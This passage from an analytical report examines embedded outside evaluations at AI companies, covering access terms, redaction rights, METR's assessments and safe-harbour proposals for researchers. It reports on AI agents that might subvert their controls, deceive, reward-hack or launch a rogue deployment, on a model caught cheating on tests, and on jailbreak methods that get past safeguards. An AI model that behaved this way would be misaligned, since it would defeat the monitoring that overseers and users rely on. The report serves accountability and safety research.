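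Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. This helps meet the condition about a range of views. Accenture meets the independence condition less well, because it already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Anthropic holds that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate. The open letter also rules out other significant business between them.

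Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published the assessment of AI research at Anthropic discussed earlier. It showed that deep access could quickly produce an important public finding. People worried about how close companies were to automating the development of more powerful models responded by calling for new regulation.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots. OpenAI lets assessors use "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

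The terms vary a great deal, as a comparison with Anthropic's agreement shows.

| Agreement | Team and length | What the evaluators can see | Contact with employees | Payment | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | METR takes no funding from AI companies | Broad remit covering risks, incidents and practices |
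| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be brought in before substantive talks with others | Unclear | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| OpenAI and METR | Length unclear; two assessments planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | METR takes no funding from AI companies | OpenAI and METR agree on the run and the access; METR sets priorities within them |
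| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | An OpenAI contact handles disputes; other contact unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Agreed subject; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
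| OpenAI and Goodfire | Length unclear | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment |

The pilots are much larger than the earlier exercises. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend roughly 500 person-days. The March exercise at Anthropic took about 15, and the Hugging Face investigation took 18. Apollo will have time to follow up on odd results and rerun its own experiments, which the Hugging Face investigators mostly did not do.

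Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI has put forward four claims for it to test: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on several earlier projects with OpenAI. One of them found that as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what a grader preferred over what users had asked for.

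A list of claims gives the project a clear end. Apollo can report that the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient to judge it. But a serious problem may be unrelated to all four claims. An employee who found such a problem could ask the responsible team about it, whereas Apollo would be going outside its agreed scope.

METR's first project at OpenAI may fill a gap left by the Hugging Face investigation, which could not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can choose what to search for within that run, conduct experiments and change direction as it learns more, which probably makes this the most open-ended of the four pilots. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another attempt to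 defeat the company's monitors.

Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If those evaluations are poor, good results on them mean little, so this may be more useful than having outsiders run another set of tests on the models. But six weeks is a short time for this work, especially when it includes Christmas. A fuller assessment is supposed to follow in early 2027, but the two sides have yet to agree on its terms.

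Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve each team member in advance and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected Transluce's conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to treat requests reasonably, since a published refusal with no explanation would reflect badly on it.

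Transluce can also appeal disputes, first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues had recommended that committee by name for unresolved concerns. The appeal is still internal, but a company's overseers have less reason than a project manager to protect a deadline.

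Goodfire's pilot differs from the others. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, a form of white-box access that outside evaluators had not yet tried on closed models when the year began. But the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but the public should not treat it as an independent check on the company.

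### Do OpenAI's pilots keep Altman's promise?

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", the phrase Altman had used. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion about the programme as a whole. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, and thought the pilots plausibly satisfied the Accord. But he worried that OpenAI mentioned the Accord and not Altman's stronger promise, as if it were quietly replacing the promise with the Accord. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

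Critics objected most to the restrictions on talking to OpenAI employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive.

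That rule could discourage the employees evaluators most need to hear from. An engineer who thinks a monitor is broken may mention it to a visiting evaluator over lunch, but is less likely to if the evaluator must first notify the company. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Von Arx. Slack is the messaging service where much of a technology company's daily work happens. Finished reports tend to leave out doubts and abandoned ideas, while old messages could show that a team had known about a fault for months. The messages would also contain private remarks and unrelated business secrets, so a company has some reason to hesitate, but it could let evaluators search only the channels of the teams they are assessing. Anthropic has been less specific in public about its messages, so METR may not be able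 to read all of them.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can use a process to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

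The reply is partly persuasive. OpenAI had never hosted several outside teams at once, and a pilot is a sensible way to find problems. The access is also deeper than almost anything it had offered before. But Altman made his promise without a standard in place, and by November OpenAI had the open letter and the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues to work from. Anthropic had adopted broader terms a month earlier, also without a standard.

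So OpenAI has kept the promise in the Accord, at least as Anthropic describes it, but has not yet kept Altman's. The pilots could still develop into something that fulfills his promise. Signs of this would include OpenAI letting evaluators contact staff without an approved list, and granting evaluators' requests unless it can explain why not. The 2027 project with Transluce, which is meant to have "broader and deeper" access, will be an early test.

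### Access and evidence

Better access would not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) made this point less than two weeks after the September pledges and asked how to ensure that access produces useful results. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and leave with only a general impression that its staff are competent and sincere, which may be accurate but does not show that a model is safe.

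To produce evidence, evaluators have to start with a claim that could turn out to be false. They can't test "We take monitoring seriously", but they could test "Our monitors flag at least 95% of attempts by agents to disable logging" by planting 100 such attempts, counting how many the monitors caught and publishing the number. If the monitors caught only 70, that would be strong evidence against the claim. OpenAI's definition of a safety claim and Apollo's four questions are both steps toward testable claims, although Apollo's questions would benefit from numbers like these.

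Evaluators also need the skill to interpret what they find. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, called evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. A repeatable test lets a second team check the first team's work, and lets the first team see whether a problem has gone away.

Even skilled evaluators with excellent access can end up unsure. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, an evaluator is most useful if it reports the range of reasonable conclusions rather than endorsing one.

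Six evaluators also can't follow everything that happens at a company whose AI agents work around the clock, so they have to sample. A company that knew which systems they would inspect, and when, could tidy up beforehand. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, as one possible design. They recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because a company's models and safeguards may change soon after a short visit ends. They would have evaluators focus first on the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.

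Judged by those recommendations, Anthropic's arrangement is better structured than OpenAI's, with an ongoing team and a broad remit. OpenAI's pilots are temporary and cover the three subjects less evenly. But OpenAI's evaluators have disclosed more about their individual terms, which makes OpenAI's shortcomings easier to see. A company that described evaluators' access only in general terms might avoid similar criticism without giving them more access.

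### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

As of early December, no embedding agreement at any of these four companies appears to be public. The companies have therefore done less than most of their leaders endorsed in September, though three months is not long to negotiate such a contract. Anthropic took about a month and OpenAI about two, but both had already hosted evaluators on their premises.

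Google and Meta have at least shown that they can share sensitive information with outsiders, since both gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* in early 2026. METR did this work under terms based on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, which sets out what evaluators should disclose about their access and independence. Either company could therefore begin with the same evaluator and terms.

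Microsoft and xAI did not take part in that report, so outsiders have less of a record against which to judge Musk and Nadella's support for embedding. The simplest way for either company to show that its leader meant what he wrote would be to name an evaluator, a start date and the systems the evaluator will be able to inspect.

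## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

After a company gives evaluators access, the two sides still have to agree on what the evaluators may publish. In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

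### The October dispute

The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises might take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October, and that Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a week later.

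Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it said, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can tell the public when it has made large cuts.

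These replies dispute less of the story than they seem to, since Anthropic confirmed that it approves some reports and OpenAI confirmed that it removes material. Anthropic's reason for approving newcomers' reports is weak. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a complicated system, but the company could send corrections and publish a reply if the evaluator rejected them. A right of approval would also let it block an accurate report. New evaluators are least able to resist, because they have no established reputation and want to be invited back.

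"Editorial independence" can also mean only that an evaluator is free to reach any conclusion, while the company decides how much of the evidence readers see. Another of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

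### What the contracts allow

Companies commonly ask to read a report before publication. OpenAI, for example, has the right to see Transluce's report in advance. The review can catch factual errors and accidental leaks, but it also lets the company influence how the report reads. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it. The changes may all have been improvements, but wording can change readers' impressions even when the facts stay the same, as with "the monitors caught 70 of 100 attacks" and "the monitors missed 30 of 100 attacks". Evaluators could publish a list of the significant changes they made after the company's comments so that readers can take this influence into account.

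A redaction right goes further, because it lets the company remove information whether or not the evaluator agrees. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and Anthropic had the same right over both reports METR published on 5 November. The agreement with Transluce has slightly softer wording, under which OpenAI can "request" redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

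A right to remove "non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns that an ordinary customer could not. A company with this right can remove almost all the evidence for the evaluator's conclusions, though it can't rewrite the conclusions themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposed a narrower right that would apply only to specified harms and only for a limited time.

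Anthropic can redact the reports of its embedded METR team but cannot veto them, so it still has to let the team publish something, even if it is only one sentence of bad news.

Evaluators who find a weakness in a company's defences may also have to wait while the company fixes it. In October, METR and Redwood described weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it existed on and before 21 July. By October, OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Waiting is reasonable when an attacker or a misbehaving model could use the description. But Transluce's published terms set no time limit for repairs, so a company could delay publication by fixing the problem slowly.

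Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests detected 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 50% from a newer internal one. The public would learn only the first figure, while the second would go to OpenAI and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep future products secret, but the restriction also covers results that wouldn't help a competitor.

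Companies can also control how evaluators use what employees tell them. OpenAI, for instance, has a process for turning informal remarks into formal statements. This is useful because an engineer's informal remark may be wrong or out of date. But a remark that a monitor "misses half of everything" might become a formal statement that "coverage is still improving". Evaluators would be better protected if they could report that they had asked for a statement and that the company had refused or taken weeks to provide one.

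The most useful protection is the right to say that the company withheld something. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and described OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of their pilot. By early December, Apollo had used this right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Readers of Apollo's eventual report will therefore know not to treat an inconclusive result as good news.

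| Work | What the company could remove or block | What the evaluator could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, with four companies | Any non-public information about itself, but not the report as a whole | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Non-public information | Which relevant information was missing |
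| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted, and whether findings depended on the missing evidence |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Non-public information, on request, and all results about internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Not public | The conditions and limitations of its work |

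### The AEF-1 standard

Readers can compare terms like these only if evaluators publish them consistently. Evaluators can do this with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of the OpenAI pilot in its final report.

Transluce's announcement already gives much of the information a reader would want, including who pays, who approves its staff and what it can't publish. Without these terms, a reader might think a lack of bad news about OpenAI's internal models means Transluce found no problems, when it is a result of the contract. But publishing the terms doesn't improve them. An evaluator still has to negotiate, and a company that dislikes its demands can look for a more accommodating evaluator.

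### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how much an evaluator may give up to get companies to take part. It covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

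METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence as a criminal investigation would, into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could robustly survive efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

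METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval, but this time no company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

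METR described the weaknesses of the arrangement in a footnote. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without anyone announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company started the process and dropped out. If companies with alarming results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR flagged redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Other redactions removed some interesting supporting details without notice in the text. The statement at the top of the report that no other important information was missing was therefore METR's opinion about material readers could not see.

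METR openly acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one example. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

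A careful author would often cut a claim like that anyway. But METR may not have been equally strict with flattering claims, and readers can't tell whether it was. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback. If one of the four companies monitored its agents much less than the others, the public would have wanted to know which one, and being named would have given that company a strong reason to improve.

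METR stood by its conclusions and called the project an excellent step forward. METR may be right that the concessions were worth making, since the four companies might not have joined on stricter terms. But it also wrote that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The companies would find it harder to explain a refusal after taking part once, so METR should be able to stop letting them withdraw silently.

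### The acceleration assessment

METR's next major project involved one company and much more sensitive information. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they saw employee surveys.

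METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

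The result depends a good deal on METR's method of analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score.

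METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would then be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit. The share matters because Anthropic's own safety threshold concerns a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

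Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

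| METR's finding | What readers can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | Whether the estimate follows from the published benchmark analysis, and how much it changes under other methods | The internal models' scores, and the redacted evidence that the estimate is about right |
| AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Whether the stated reasoning makes sense | The share itself, since METR gave no breakdown by stage of training |
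| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | Very little | Most of the analysis of bottlenecks |

Even the first finding depends on information that outsiders can't reproduce. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Scores from Anthropic's internal models make that argument much harder to believe. Anthropic allowed METR to publish a chart that included these scores, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce would not permit such a chart.

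Readers can also consider evidence about whether METR's judgement deserves trust. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have simply found what it was looking for. He also notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had recently given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. However, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

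Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. Cancelling a line of inquiry can keep information from the public as effectively as redaction, and it is harder to notice. Readers know about this cancellation only because METR could disclose it.

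METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This is fair, because the published analysis shows that a large acceleration is likely but doesn't settle whether the best estimate is 1.4 or 2, or how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators can publish only what they learn, and they learn a great deal from employees. On 1 October 2026, Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive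 information* (2026).

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

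OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported this in slightly different words. OpenAI did not say what the researchers had shared or which rules they had broken.

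The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even if Korbak's job was to talk to METR, he could have told it something he was not allowed to share. OpenAI could also have applied a clear policy unfairly. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what kind of information each person shared, what the policy said about it, and whether the recipient had already agreed to keep such information confidential. OpenAI could disclose all of that without revealing the information itself.

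The dismissals could make evaluations worse whichever side is right. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of the matter had discouraged employees from speaking freely about safety. An employee who doesn't know exactly why a colleague lost his job after talking to METR has good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. Six weeks later, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limited substantive conversations to approved staff, which at least makes clear who can talk, though not what they can say.

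A better agreement would specify in writing which information employees can give an evaluator. It would also protect anyone who makes an honest mistake, as long as the evaluator is bound to keep the information secret. Telling a secret to a METR researcher under a confidentiality agreement is very different from telling it to a competitor, because the company can still stop the researcher from publishing it.

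### Are there better ways to keep secrets?

Companies have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic's reasons for the November redactions are both commercial and safety-related, because information that speeds up other developers would hurt its business and might also accelerate a dangerous race. Rivals could use detailed estimates of algorithmic progress to see which kinds of research were producing results. A general statement about whether Anthropic expects a particular bottleneck would be much less useful to them.

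Some of the measures that Reuters described would protect secrets without changing evaluators' reports. A company that fears evaluators will carry ideas to a rival can ask individual evaluators not to work inside both companies at once. This would make it somewhat harder for evaluators to compare companies, but an organisation like METR could send different people to each. Having employees watch evaluators at work is a worse idea, because nobody will confide in an evaluator while a company employee is watching.

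Another safeguard is to give a board committee the complete report, as OpenAI and Transluce have agreed. The committee can question executives about findings withheld from the public, so executives have less reason to redact something just because it is embarrassing. But the committee belongs to the organisation that the evaluators are assessing. Even if its members are conscientious, other researchers still can't check the evidence, and the public can't tell whether the committee acted on it.

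A government body could read the full report without a stake in the company's success. The American testing centre has the technical staff to use the report well, but the informal reports to the White House that PBS News described might make companies worry about how politicians would use their secrets. Mowshowitz accepted the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, an idea he credited to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A company can't decline a subpoena as it could an evaluator's request, but members of Congress would need expert help to interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous.

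That ambiguity is a good reason to show the redacted evidence to a second group of evaluators, under the same confidentiality rules. They could publish a short statement on whether they agreed with METR's estimate and, if not, what range they would give. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, without publishing any more of them. If two teams with different views read the same files and both estimated a speed-up of about two, readers would have much better evidence than they have now.

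Companies could also let evaluators publish less precise versions of sensitive figures. For example, Anthropic might refuse to disclose an exact estimate of its algorithmic progress but allow METR to say it was "between 1.5 and 3 times the earlier rate". A rival would learn little from such a wide range, but readers could still see whether it supported METR's conclusion. The evaluator should choose the wording, because a company could choose a range that hides bad news, much as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" concealed how close its private estimate was to two.

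When the two sides disagree about a redaction, someone other than the company should decide. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's board committee, which is better than no appeal, but a referee chosen by both sides would be more independent. The referee could read the disputed passage and decide whether it fell under one of the agreed reasons for secrecy. They would need technical knowledge and would have to work quickly, or a dispute could hold up an urgent warning.

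Redactions could also expire. Forecasts about the next model lose most of their commercial value once that model is on sale, and describing a weakness in a monitoring system is less dangerous after the company has replaced the system. An agreement could restore redacted passages after a year unless the company gave a new reason to withhold them. Details that could help someone build a weapon might have to stay secret indefinitely, but much of what Anthropic removed in November 2026 could probably be public by the end of 2027.

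## What can researchers without an agreement do?

An academic with an ordinary paid account doesn't have to argue about redactions, because no company has a right to read the paper before publication. But the academic sees only what a customer sees, and the company that provides the account can close it.

Researchers without an agreement have still found many flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers discovered after models were already on sale. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing prompts in languages with little training data. Others used developers' own fine-tuning services to remove models' safety training with methods designed to escape detection.

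### Terms of service

Work like this often breaks the developer's rules. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 bars users from deliberately getting around Claude's safeguards, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Users also need permission to train a model on Claude's outputs, which could rule out harmless experiments such as training a small detector on examples of Claude lying. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban anyone it suspects of breaking the rules, and opening a second account to get around a ban also breaks them. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the policy is part of a contract with people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps, so a jailbreak could in principle also lead to a lawsuit.

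Anthropic's new rule against needless cruelty to its models does not cover "model testing and research", according to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. The rule therefore does not stop researchers from being cruel to Claude in an experiment, though they still need permission to jailbreak it.

The best-documented bans come from the image generator company Midjourney. After the artist Reid Southen helped show that it had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Its terms warned that if a user's copyright violations cost the company money, it would "come find You and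 collect that money from You".

Southen co-authored the safe harbour paper, so this is partly his own account. Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons.

OpenAI has also described outside testing as hacking. When The New York Times sued it over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its model during its research. Defending itself against a wealthy opponent is very different from suing an academic, but the allegation gave researchers a reason to wonder how a company might describe their own methods.

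Longpre and colleagues asked other researchers how such risks affect their work. Some wait for someone else to go first, then copy what that person did without being penalized. Others choose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, or share their findings only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations within the authors' own circle. It also leaves out anyone who gave up such research, so it may understate the problem.

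### Studying a product that changes

Researchers who keep their accounts have to study a product that the company can change at any time. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic soon stopped hiding its limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5. However, results from before that change remain hard to interpret.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. A set of questions that triggered 40 blocks in July might have triggered only six after the change, and a researcher who didn't know about the change could easily conclude that the model itself had become more willing to help. With a closed product, testers often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the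 model declined to answer or the website cut off the reply.

A model can also become unavailable. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 in June, within days of its release. According to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026), it was back by 2 July, after the US government lifted its export controls. Researchers could then resume interrupted studies, but when a company permanently retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

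Customers usually can't see the raw chain of thought either, and asking for it can be risky. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed warnings to people who tried to make its o1 model reveal its reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounties for generative AI, complained that the warning hindered his safety research. When METR tested GPT-5, it used the model's raw reasoning to catch it cheating. An academic who ran the same tests through an ordinary account might have seen only a good score.

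### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their products in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts.

The main legal worry is being sued under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets around technical locks on copyrighted material. Under the proposal, the company would declare good-faith research authorised, promise not to sue under Section 1201, and waive any of its own terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been in good faith.

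The company could not be the only judge of good faith. In a dispute, the researcher could show a court that they had followed the published rules. Protection would depend on what people did rather than who they were, so a criminal could not get it just by claiming to be a scientist.

A company can waive only its own right to sue. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures may commit a crime if it does, and only a government can protect them from prosecution. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other companies, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

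Protecting accounts is harder, because a company can't wait for a court to decide whether alarming requests come from a scientist or an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the company could trace misuse back to it. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as a go-between for research on its social media data. Alternatively, a company could let suspended researchers appeal under published criteria, ideally to outside reviewers, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

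Advance approval suits large universities, but a hobbyist with no institution would have to rely on the appeals process. The authors acknowledged that a company could also undermine advance approval by accepting only a few friendly institutions. They wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers, to help choose which institutions are accepted.

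In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company had listed, avoid harming other users, and stop if they came across private data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

### Which parts companies have adopted

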